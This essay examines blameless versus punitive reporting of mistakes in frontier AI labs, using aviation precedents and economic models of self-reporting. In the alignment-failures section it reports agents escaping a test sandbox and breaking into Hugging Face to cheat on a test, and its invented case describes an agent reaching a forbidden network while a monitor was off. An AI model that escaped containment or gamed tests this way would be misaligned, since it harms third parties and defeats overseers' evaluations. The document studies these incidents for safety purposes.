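# Punitive compliance and blameless reporting in AI labs

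## What do punitive compliance and blameless reporting mean in an AI lab?

Punitive compliance and blameless reporting are two ways for an organisation to deal with employees who break its safety rules or make mistakes. Under punitive compliance, managers discipline whoever breaks the rules, and owning up makes little or no difference. Under blameless reporting, the organisation collects accounts of what went wrong to find the causes, and doesn't punish anyone for what the accounts reveal. People in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have argued over the two for decades. Companies that build advanced AI now face the same choice, because the first person to notice that an AI system is misbehaving may be an engineer who has just broken a rule.

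A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The boundary is loose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts any general-purpose system at most a year behind the best performers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no computing-power threshold, and includes specialised models and robots. Either definition works here. Much of the risk arises inside these companies, while staff train and test systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. A model can do harm even if the company never offers it to customers (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026).

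### Alignment failures and near misses

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, and it need not involve rebellion. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) could exploit flaws in software. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report later classed this as "reward hacking", meaning that a model finds an unintended way to earn its reward without doing the task as designed. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically" and would not call the agent rogue.

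The immediate consequences were limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), but another company suffered a break-in, so this was a small accident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a late catch. Odd behaviour that staff notice before anyone outside gets hurt is a near miss, and OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

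The standard argument for studying near misses comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) argues that accidents in well-defended industries become too rare to guide safety decisions. The fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed at around one per million departures for 25 years, and at that rate the difference between a good year and a bad one is mostly chance. Managers who want to know how safe their operations are have to learn from incidents, near misses and other "free lessons".

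Reason's "Swiss cheese" model explains why near misses are informative. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it. Some holes come from mistakes and violations by the people at the controls, others from old decisions about design, staffing or procedures. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. In a near miss most of them did, so an investigator can find them without an accident having happened. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the model treats failure as random, when accidents can also come from parts that interact badly while each works as designed. That seems to me a sound warning about where to look, but near misses are still informative, and Kroll and colleagues themselves want organisations to examine their own conduct after one.

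Aviation has few accidents because it has spent a century removing their causes, while frontier AI has few serious ones on record partly because the systems are new. In both fields the accidents are too few to learn from, and AI labs have the added problem that last year's record describes older models. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore urges organisations that deploy AI to set up easy channels for reporting near misses and protected routes for passing warnings upwards. It treats near misses as evidence about the health of the whole system rather than as isolated anecdotes.

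Public institutions so far do little to help labs learn from near misses. The OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes, so it excludes near misses. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Learning from a near miss in a lab therefore depends largely on the lab's own staff, and on what they expect to happen to them if they report it.

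### An invented case

Suppose an engineer is looking after a training run, the long computation in which a model learns. Late on a Friday, the run crashes. The lab's rules require a second person to approve any restart. They also require a monitor, a program that watches what the agents in the run do on the network. The approver does not answer, and the monitor has been slowing everything down, so the engineer restarts the run without approval and with the monitor off. On Monday, the engineer reads the logs and sees that an agent reached a network it should not have been able to reach. Nothing appears damaged.

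The same logs now contain both an alignment near miss and a policy violation, which means a person broke a lab rule. The engineer can hardly report one without the other, because anyone who looks into the near miss will ask who approved the restart and why the monitor has no record of the weekend. An anonymous report would not help much, because only a few people could have restarted the run. Safety specialists would call such a report a self-report, since it reveals the reporter's own error or violation. With the monitor off, the engineer may be the only person who knows what happened. An engineer who stays silent faces no consequences this week, but the route to the network stays open for the next agent.

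### Punishment, blame and just culture

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, traces the punitive response to what he calls the person approach. On this view, unsafe acts come from the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of individuals, so the remedies are discipline, retraining, the threat of litigation and "naming, blaming, and shaming". On the rival system approach, people will err even in the best organisations, so the task is to find out how and why the defences failed. Reason grants that people do choose between safe and unsafe conduct, and that blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying and legally convenient. But he reports that about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were found to be blameless, and he points out that the same circumstances lead different people into similar errors. Dismissing the lab's engineer would leave the approver unreachable on Friday evenings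 and the monitor slowing the run.

Blameless reporting puts the system approach into practice. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that investigate failures to improve the system, without treating individual blame as the main remedy. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization also requires investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's maxim, "Blame is the enemy of safety," to bring the idea into writing on AI.

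Reason wrote in 1998 that a blanket amnesty is "neither feasible nor desirable", because a small proportion of unsafe acts are reckless and deserve severe sanctions. Workers usually know who habitually bends the rules, and management loses credibility when those people go unpunished. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, repeats the point almost word for word in its guidance and recommends a "just culture" instead, a middle position that protects people who make honest mistakes and disciplines those whose wrongdoing is reckless or deliberate. Staff should feel encouraged to share safety information and should also know where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is, although Dekker, in *Just culture*, questions whether guidance can rest on a clear line.

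Drawing the line requires sorting conduct. The usual scheme comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who moved from aviation safety to healthcare. He described it in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). The responses in the table come from University of Utah Health's *Tough safety calls*, and the AI examples are invented.

| Kind of conduct | Marx's example | Example in an AI lab | Usual response |
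|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Driving over the speed limit without noticing | Mistyping a setting, so that the monitor never starts | Console |
| Risky shortcut ("at-risk behavior") | Skipping a check of a patient's identity to save time | Skipping an approval that colleagues also skip when the approver is slow | Coach |
| Reckless or deliberate act | Driving drunk | Switching off the monitor after an agent has already tried to get out | Sanction |

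Marx wants managers to judge the choice and ignore the outcome, so a reckless person should face the same action whether or not anyone came to harm. A manager who follows "no harm, no foul" would overlook a reckless near miss but harshly punish an honest error that happened to end badly.

People can break the same rule through different kinds of conduct. Reason retells an example from Marx in which three technicians each miss a crack while inspecting an aircraft at night. The first uses the work stand and bright lights that the airline requires. The second walks underneath with a flashlight to save himself effort. The third finds the stand broken and no lights available, with the shift short-handed and the aircraft about to leave, and decides that a flashlight inspection is better than none. The second and third departed from the same procedure, but Reason regards the second as a corner-cutter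 and holds the company responsible for the third. He adds that a survey in the nuclear industry traced about 60% of human performance problems to inadequate or unworkable procedures. Marx went further when he told PSNet that some policy violations "are going to be the right thing to do".

The engineer's case therefore depends on facts that the logs may not show, such as whether colleagues restart runs this way every month or whether the agent had given trouble before. It also depends on how the lab words its policy on what to punish. PSNet's summary of *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a primer Marx wrote in 2001, lists knowing violations as one of four separate concepts. *Understanding error culture in veterinary medicine*, a survey of veterinarians, has "deliberate rule violations" as its third class, where Marx in 2007 had recklessness. The engineer knew the rule and chose to break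 it, so a lab that punishes every deliberate violation would punish the engineer. A lab that punishes only recklessness might treat the same act as a risky shortcut and just talk to the engineer about it. Specialists have devised tests for such cases, but an engineer deciding on Monday morning whether to report has to guess how a manager would apply them.

### Three protections that people confuse

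A lab that says it protects people who report may be promising quite different things.

Anti-retaliation protection is a promise not to punish someone for raising a concern, but it need not excuse what that person did. A manager could thank the engineer for the report and still discipline them for the restart without breaking the promise.

Self-report immunity is a promise to waive or reduce the penalty for a violation that the person reports. It is the protection that addresses the engineer's actual fear. It can come with conditions, such as that the report is prompt or that the act was not reckless, and each condition gives a nervous employee something to worry about.

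In a blame-free analysis, investigators look for causes and do not assign fault in their write-up. This alone does not prevent the personnel department from opening a disciplinary case on the same facts.

Writers on AI sometimes treat just culture and protection from retaliation as the same thing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes just culture as a culture without retaliation for speaking up and reporting problems. This leaves out how just culture deals with the reporter's own conduct. Lab policies can have the same gap. A passage of OpenAI's safety framework, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), invites any employee to raise possible violations and promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" where a report proves true. That is reassuring to an employee reporting someone else, but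 an engineer reporting their own mistake could read it as a warning.

Hospitals have had longer than AI labs to get this right, but ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes leaders who can recite the correct definitions but whose personnel policies keep an unjust disciplinary process in place. A lab could also make the opposite mistake by granting the engineer immunity and never analysing the report, which would leave the network open.

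These protections all apply to the reporter, but a warning also needs a recipient. Escalation means passing the warning to someone with the authority to stop or change the activity. The lab is barely better off if the engineer tells a sympathetic colleague who cannot pause the run. Kroll and colleagues stress that permission to raise a concern does not prevent the outcome unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive.

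### A testable question

In principle, a researcher could measure whether a warning like the engineer's reaches someone who can act on it, and how soon, under each approach. The delay runs from when an employee first sees the sign, here on Monday morning, to when someone with authority over the run knows about it. The researcher could compare labs with different rules, or one lab before and after it changed them.

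The number of reports is a much weaker measure, though it is the one organisations usually have. A rise may mean that staff have become more candid or that more is going wrong, and nobody knows how many events went unreported. Discipline may also affect what people do before there is anything to report. If the engineer had feared it more, the monitor might have stayed on, and it could have raised the alarm on Saturday without anyone having to confess. A fair comparison has to count both the warnings gained this way under punitive compliance and those lost because staff keep quiet.

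## Why would punishment make people hide or report a mistake?

The same penalty can discourage an employee from breaking a rule and, if they break it anyway, from admitting it. Economists who study law enforcement have analysed both decisions with a little algebra.

### The decision to report

Suppose an employee has already broken a rule. Let p be the chance that the lab finds out without a report, D the penalty if it does, and d the penalty after a self-report. Let n be the net private gain from reporting apart from penalties, such as relief or the satisfaction of seeing a hazard fixed, minus the effort and embarrassment. Silence costs the employee pD on average. A report costs d for certain but brings n. A self-interested person therefore reports when

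d < pD + n

Suppose dismissal counts as a penalty of 10, and let D = 10, n = 0 and p = 0.1. The expected penalty for staying silent is then 1. If the lab applies the full penalty even to people who come forward (d = 10), reporting brings a certain penalty of 10, so the person stays silent. Immunity (d = 0) would get the lab the report, but so would any d below 1, such as 0.9, so full immunity is not strictly necessary in this model. If better monitoring raises p to 0.5, the expected penalty for silence rises to 5, and the lab can set d at almost 5 and still get the report.

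When n is zero, the employee reports if d/D is less than p. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so doubling both doesn't change the decision. In this version, people stay silent because reporting doesn't reduce their penalty enough, whether the penalties are mild or harsh.

But most people have some other reason to report, so the severity of the penalty matters too. Suppose n = 2 and the lab gives no discount. If both penalties are 10, the penalty for reporting is 10 and the right-hand side is only 3, so the employee stays silent. If both are 2, the penalty for reporting is 2 and the right-hand side is 2.2, so the employee reports. When the penalty is mild, conscience can be enough to make someone report, even if the penalty applies to everyone.

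The engineer who restarted the training run is unlikely to be caught (p is low), because switching off the monitor prevented a record of what happened. Somebody may eventually ask who approved the restart, but the engineer can reasonably guess that nobody will. If p is 0.1, the lab has to cut the penalty for a reported mistake by more than 90% to get a report on Monday morning. If the lab automatically checked for unapproved restarts and caught half of them, a cut of slightly more than half would be enough.

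### Leniency without more violations

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that such discounts need not encourage violations. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p, and anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act pays a sanction s. People commit the act if its benefit to them is at least ps. If offenders can instead report themselves and pay a smaller sanction r without being examined, they do so when r is no more than ps, so their expected sanction is the smaller of r and ps.

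If the authority sets r equal to ps, offenders face the same expected punishment as before, so the same people commit the act. But every offender now reports, which saves the authority the cost of examining them.

In the lab's example, ps is 1. If the penalty for confessing is exactly 1, the employee is indifferent between confessing and staying silent, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that indifferent people tell the truth. A cautious lab would set the penalty at 0.9. A shortcut worth 0.5 to the engineer is still not worth taking, because even the penalty for confessing is larger than that. Under full immunity, the shortcut is worth taking, because the engineer can report it and face no penalty. The result therefore supports a reduced penalty for confessing to deliberate violations and counts against a blanket amnesty. It also extends to accidents, where people choose how much care to take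 and report any harm that follows.

The basic model assumes that people are indifferent to risk, that examinations are always accurate and that sanctions cost society nothing to impose. Relaxing these assumptions mostly strengthens the case for self-reporting. People who dislike risk find a small, certain penalty easier to bear than a gamble on a large one. Inaccurate examinations call for a smaller r, but they make self-reporting more valuable by comparison, because without it the authority would need more examinations to deter the same people. Costly sanctions also favour self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell mention employers, who can avoid some dismissals by being more lenient with staff who admit to pilfering or drug use. But the cost of processing reports can cancel the savings from self-reporting.

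Kaplow and Shavell value self-reporting mainly because it reduces the need for inspections, but they note in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may also help limit the damage. Early warning is the benefit that matters most to an AI lab, since knowing that an agent can reach the network is probably worth much more than a few hours of an auditor's time. The lab therefore has a reason to set d somewhat below pD and accept a few more shortcuts in exchange for more reliable warnings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to companies that report to a government, suggesting that adverse event reporting may work better with safe harbors or other incentives.

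The discount should also depend on timing. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suspect should get a large reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one when the case is nearly complete. If another agent uses the engineer's route a month later and investigators start asking questions, p rises. The engineer may then confess for a modest discount, but the warning comes late.

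*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) reaches a similar ranking for bad news in general. In their model, an employee works on a project, privately sees a sign of how it will turn out, and decides what to tell the boss. The best contract pays most for success, less for a failure the employee warned about, and least for a failure without warning.

The boss can reward the warning at no extra cost as long as she does nothing that hides how the project would have ended. If she cancels it, she never finds out, so she has a harder time telling a lazy employee from an unlucky one. Levitt and Snyder conclude that she may do better by promising to continue some projects even when she expects them to lose money. A lab should not copy that promise where outsiders would bear the losses. But it has the same problem, because once it stops a run in response to a warning, it cannot see how much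 harm the team's carelessness would have caused.

### What punishment can achieve

There is good evidence that punishment sometimes prevents violations. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) studied a July 2022 reform of speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. For driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from A$183 to A$431 and the demerit points rose from one to three. A driver who collects 12 points in three years can lose their licence. Among drivers whom fixed cameras caught in this band, the share who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, a drop of 13%. In the other bands, fines rose but points did not, and reoffending did not detectably change. If the same holds in AI labs, a warning that counts towards dismissal should deter an engineer more than a smaller bonus would.

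The reform also seems to have encouraged evasion. The registered owner of a car can name someone else as the driver, and mobile cameras may photograph the car from behind. When Gauriot and Wisniewska compared successive 30-day periods, they found that owners passed on roughly 30% to 60% more of their mobile-camera fines in the 11–12 km/h band after the reform. Their other method gave a less certain result that depended on how many days around the reform they included, and they could not tell honest transfers from false ones. There was no such increase with fixed cameras, which photograph the driver's face. So tougher penalties worked best where the evidence identified the offender, which is less likely in a run without a monitor.

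Theoretical work also raises doubts about whether harsher penalties reduce violations. In two of the monitoring regimes that *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) analyses, raising the penalty does not reduce violations, even though it lowers the amount of monitoring needed to deter someone. Higher penalties do reduce violations when the enforcer follows the best possible monitoring policy over time, as the standard view from the economist Gary Becker predicts. A lab that toughens its penalties without considering how it monitors may therefore gain nothing.

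Punishment can also encourage reporting if it targets concealment. Suppose the lab keeps d the same but raises D from 10 to 20 for anyone who hides a violation. With p at 0.1, an employee will now report whenever d is below 2, rather than below 1. Hit-and-run laws take this approach with drivers, generally making it a crime not to report an accident. An employer has less scope to do this because dismissal is usually the harshest penalty it can impose. If the lab dismisses people for the violation itself, it has no further penalty to add for hiding it, so its threat to punish concealment is credible only if it treats the violation more leniently.

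Hit-and-run accidents also show what can happen when d falls. In 2015 California began to license drivers who were in the country without authorisation, and it issued more than 600,000 licences in the first year. *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* found no discernible short-term effect on the number of accidents, but the rate of hit-and-run accidents fell, probably because drivers who stayed at the scene had less reason to fear deportation or losing their car. This gives some support to leniency. The parallel is imperfect, since California made the underlying conduct legal, while a lab that forgives an unapproved restart still wants people to get approval.

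### What the model leaves out

Some of the motives the model omits can be included in n. Shame makes n negative. If shame is worth −1 to the engineer, the right-hand side of the inequality falls to zero, and even full immunity no longer produces a report. Loyalty can also make n negative, because the engineer's account will expose the approver who did not answer on Friday. But an engineer who worries about what the next agent might do has a positive n, and a lab can raise n by making reports quick to file and thanking people for them.

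Futility lowers n as well. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), more than 40,000 federal employees answered questions about what would affect a decision to report wrongdoing. Here is how many said that each concern would matter to at least some extent:

| Concern | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Having sufficient proof | 74% |
| The matter might not be serious enough | 58% |
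| Nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| Damage to relationships with co-workers | 41% |
| Being suspended, demoted or fired | 37% |
| Being seen as disloyal | 32% |

Formal punishment comes well down the list of reasons employees give for not reporting. Similarly, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 had not reported it, and the most common reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done. These surveys probably understate how much fear of punishment deters people from reporting their own mistakes. They ask about wrongdoing in general, which is mostly other people's, and someone who is confessing presumably fears dismissal more. Employees may also prefer to blame their silence on management's inaction rather than their own fear. Still, a lab could offer full immunity and get few reports if staff believe that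 nobody reads them.

Ambiguity is harder to fit into the model, because a person who sees nothing wrong never gets as far as deciding whether to report it. In the engineer's case nothing appeared damaged, which could mean that the lab was lucky, or that the network is robust and the monitor was unnecessary. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that people tend towards the second reading, judging near misses as successes and feeling safer after them. Changing d won't help with this, but clear examples of near misses might, as might a rule that staff should report whatever they are unsure about.

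The model also assumes that the employee knows d. Suppose a lab promises immunity, and then a colleague who recently reported a problem loses their job without explanation. The colleague may have done something reckless, or the dismissal may have had nothing to do with the report, but privacy rules may prevent the lab from saying so. The engineer now thinks there is a one in five chance that the lab will break its promise and impose the full penalty for a report. The expected d rises from 0 to 2, which is more than the expected penalty for silence, so the engineer says nothing. In general, with n at zero, a promise of immunity works only if staff think the lab is less likely to break it than to discover the violation on its own. When p is 0.1, they must think the chance of a broken promise is below one in ten.

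Staff do draw such inferences. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board reports that employees watch how managers treat their peers and judge management accordingly. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report also perceived reprisals or threats. AI labs give their staff little written assurance to counter a bad example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of 12 developers a score of 10% or lower on speak-up culture. A lab that dismisses someone for concealment can limit the damage by explaining as much as it lawfully can. Staff will then raise their estimate of D, rather than guess at the reason and perhaps raise their estimate of d.

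### Measuring the reporting rate

A lab cannot tell from the raw count of reports whether a change to its disciplinary rules worked, because a rise could mean that more incidents occurred or that staff reported a larger share of them. In a well-known hospital study, the better-led units reported more errors.

Managers who receive few or no reports may be too quick to assume that little has gone wrong. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* describes laboratory experiments in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Without repeated feedback, the receiving players were not suspicious enough of silence.

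Researchers can count every event only in an artificial world, such as the simulated society of AI agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). When one rule was changed so that victims and witnesses could file a report from any place, reports per crime rose from 0.161 to 0.325. These were AI agents reporting on one another, so the result is weak evidence of how engineers confess. It does show that the right quantity to measure is reports as a share of events.

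A real lab can estimate that share with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they cannot see all at once. Suppose staff report 30 near misses in a year, and auditors who haven't seen the reports find 40 in the logs. Twelve events are on both lists, so staff reported 30% of the events the auditors found. If the auditors' events are typical, staff reported 30% of all events, and their 30 reports mean there were about 100 events in total. The two lists together contain 58 different events, so staff and auditors both missed about 42.

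The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95% interval runs from about 75 to 157 events, which puts the reporting rate between 19% and 40%. A lab would need a large change in how often people report mistakes, or several years of data, before it could attribute the change to a new policy.

A worse problem arises when both methods find only the obvious events. Suppose the 100 events in the example were all obvious, such as crashes that leave a clear trace, and another 100 left almost no trace and appeared on neither list. The calculation would still give 100, but the true total would be 200 and the true reporting rate 15%. The engineer's near miss could easily be one of the hidden events, because the monitor was off and the only witness has a reason to keep quiet. Auditors can reduce the problem by thoroughly examining runs chosen at random, instead of looking where alarms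 have already gone off, but they cannot recover a record that nobody made.

In medicine, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* compared two French sources on kidney injuries caused by drugs. A review of a specific group of patients identified 75% of the cases, while the database of voluntary reports contained 6.1%. If an AI lab's reporting rate were close to 6.1%, its incident log would be a poor guide to what its models do.

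### Measuring delay

In the reporting rate, a report that arrives after the damage counts the same as one that prevents it. The second measure is therefore the delay between the first sign of a mistake and its escalation. If the engineer sees the first sign in the logs on Monday morning and tells the head of the training run on Thursday morning, the delay is three days, even if a friend on the team heard about it on Monday afternoon.

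The lab should also record when the sign first appeared in the logs, which in this case was during the weekend. If it started timing on Monday, it would miss any warning that came earlier because stricter discipline had kept the monitor on.

The average delay before staff escalate an event can be misleading, because it leaves out events that nobody escalates. If a lab's staff escalate 30 of 100 near misses within a day and never mention the other 70, the average delay is under a day. A better measure is the share of the estimated total number of events that reached someone with authority within a day, a week or a month. The same lab would score 30% at every deadline.

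## What happened when aviation stopped punishing people who reported?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 approached Dulles Airport, outside Washington, through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

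Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at night and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots discovered their error after landing and reported it through United's new internal scheme. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a short history of the national reporting system that followed the crash, United then warned all its own pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines. Linda Connell, a former director of the national system, told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that United had also informed the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which replied that it "didn't know what to do with the information".

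The United pilots admitted their error and their employer acted on it, but nobody had the job of passing the warning on. Fear of punishment did not cause this failure. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crash revealed the need for a shared system. When the FAA tried to build one, fear of punishment became the main obstacle.

### Why the FAA handed the reports to NASA

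From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran an earlier scheme to collect reports of near midair collisions, and at first it promised immunity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts testimony to Congress that the FAA withdrew the promise after about a year, that reports then fell dramatically, and that the agency ended the scheme because so few came in. The witnesses were defending immunity in a later scheme, so they had a reason to stress this episode.

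The FAA tried again in May 1975. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular announcing the new scheme, the FAA conceded that many incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement action. It offered to waive discipline for everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

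Hardly anyone took up the FAA's offer. Connell told AOPA that the FAA had received no reports after six months. Eisenbraun writes that reports rose roughly tenfold when NASA took over. That implies the FAA had received a few, but he too describes its scheme as a failure.

The reports went to the FAA, which could suspend a pilot's licence. The agency promised anonymity only to those who asked in writing, and only as far as the law allowed. Many in aviation also believed that it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier joint study of near collisions. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

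So the FAA asked NASA, which researches aviation and has no power to discipline pilots, to run a reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders. Its designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but it was soon receiving more than 5,000.

The waiver was much the same in 1975 and 1976, so it cannot explain the difference. But in 1976 NASA read the reports instead of the FAA. Organisations representing pilots and controllers also agreed to recommend the new system, after the FAA made concessions such as removing the names of airlines from the database. Their support may have mattered as much as NASA's neutrality, though they would hardly have supported a scheme that the FAA ran alone. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, a later director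 of the system, thought that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but considered it essential that nobody could use the reports against the people who made them.

### What happens to a report

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which is the current circular, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes the event on a NASA form, online or by post. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
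2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with copies to the FAA. These reports keep their names.
3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for more detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
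5. Analysts delete anything else that could identify people, enter selected reports in a public database and destroy the originals.

According to the FAA, NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

The reporter gets two separate protections. The first is that the FAA does not ask NASA for reports and does not use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The second applies when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw it. The FAA may then investigate and record a violation, but it imposes no fine and does not suspend the person's licence if all of these conditions hold:

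- The person proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no waiver but keeps the first protection. In the reporting model, telling NASA does not raise the chance that the FAA will catch the pilot, so the expected penalty is the same with or without a report. Even a slight wish to see a hazard fixed then makes reporting worthwhile. The program can therefore obtain reports of deliberate violations without forgiving them.

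Confidentiality would work less well for the engineer who restarted the training run. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, so an account of a missed altitude doesn't identify the reporter once the names are removed. But only a few people could have restarted the run. Confidentiality also limits what the recipient can do. Reynard explains that NASA's analysts may question the reporter but may not contact others to verify the story. A lab would need to examine the run's logs straight away.

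### The argument over immunity

The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver in March 1979, arguing that it weakened deterrence, though he would have kept the reports confidential. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had stopped another 116. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation, although this was a very good way to learn about near misses.

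His critics thought he overstated the damage. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA within the 45 days allowed whether someone had filed a report. The system's managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. These figures suggest that few violators used the waiver to escape punishment, but they do not show how many pilots took less care because of it.

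The two sides compromised. From July 1979, the waiver protected only the person who filed the report, and they had to prove they had filed it. The FAA would finish its investigation and could record a violation, which would make the person ineligible for the waiver next time. In return, reporters got 10 days to file instead of five. Eisenbraun worried that people with a violation on their record would stop reporting.

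If the narrower waiver deterred some people from reporting, the total number of reports does not show it. Reynard counted more than 297,000 reports in the system's first 19 years, an average of over 15,000 a year, about three times the rate before the compromise. NASA received 106,087 in 2023. Growth in air traffic must account for some of the increase, and airlines now forward copies of reports from their own schemes. But people clearly still filed many reports under the narrower waiver, and Reynard believed that the original one would have provoked the FAA into ending the system.

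In 2015 the FAA softened its enforcement more generally. Under a policy it called the Compliance Philosophy, inspectors respond to honest mistakes, flawed procedures and lapses in skill with training or better procedures. They reserve legal enforcement mainly for people who act recklessly or deliberately, or who won't cooperate. The policy reduces the penalty for a mistake whether or not the pilot reported it, so it should produce more reports only from people who have some other reason to come forward.

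The number of reports to NASA hardly changed, from 92,228 in 2015 to 91,970 in 2016 and 94,302 in 2017. This is weak evidence against the policy, because people who reported to NASA were already protected and so had little to gain. Pilots may have become more open with FAA inspectors, but that would not appear in NASA's figures.

### How Denmark lost its reports and got them back

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports. Airlines protested, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to figures that Christensen, then a director of the authority, presented in *Learning from Incidents* (2007).

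Parliament changed the law unanimously, and the new system began in August 2001. Pilots, controllers and others now had to report hazards that fell short of an accident or serious incident. The authority could not lawfully disclose the reports, and nobody could be prosecuted on the basis of a report they had filed. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports from pilots had risen by more than 75% after two years. The authority received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About 24% concerned air traffic control, including many events of a type that had previously gone unreported. Reporting continued at about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen's later figures.

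Part of the rise may have been a recovery from the earlier fall. If reports had stayed at their 1998 level until the law changed, a 75% increase would have brought them to about 88% of the 1996 level. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the secrecy and the protection from prosecution together, so their effects cannot be separated using the totals. The duty probably did less than the other two to increase reports of mistakes that only the reporter knew about, because the authority could rarely catch anyone who stayed silent. The earlier fall is easier to interpret because it followed disclosure.

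The Netherlands had a similar experience with prosecution. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam abandoned a take-off when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers. The court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports fell by 50%, according to Moxon. A lab could have the same problem if it put the engineer through a long disciplinary inquiry, even if it imposed no penalty.

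Dekker and Laursen see a general pattern in which reports increase hugely when a system becomes confidential, and fall sharply or stop when a court threatens to expose the people who contributed. It is hard to believe that a trial halved the number of dangerous events in Dutch air traffic control, so the drop in reports there is good evidence that people became less candid.

### When the employer receives the report

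ASRS protects a pilot from the FAA, but not from the airline. Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) are closer to a lab's situation because the employer runs them. The airline, the pilots' union and the FAA usually sign an agreement under which the FAA gives limited immunity to people who report their mistakes to the company. The airline can then investigate and fix its own procedures, which NASA, which runs ASRS, cannot do.

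In *ASRS*, NASA also lists the weaknesses of company schemes. People may be less frank because they worry about legal liability, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. If the company doesn't share its reports, other airlines can't learn from them, as happened after United's near miss. Most airlines with an ASAP support sharing their data with NASA.

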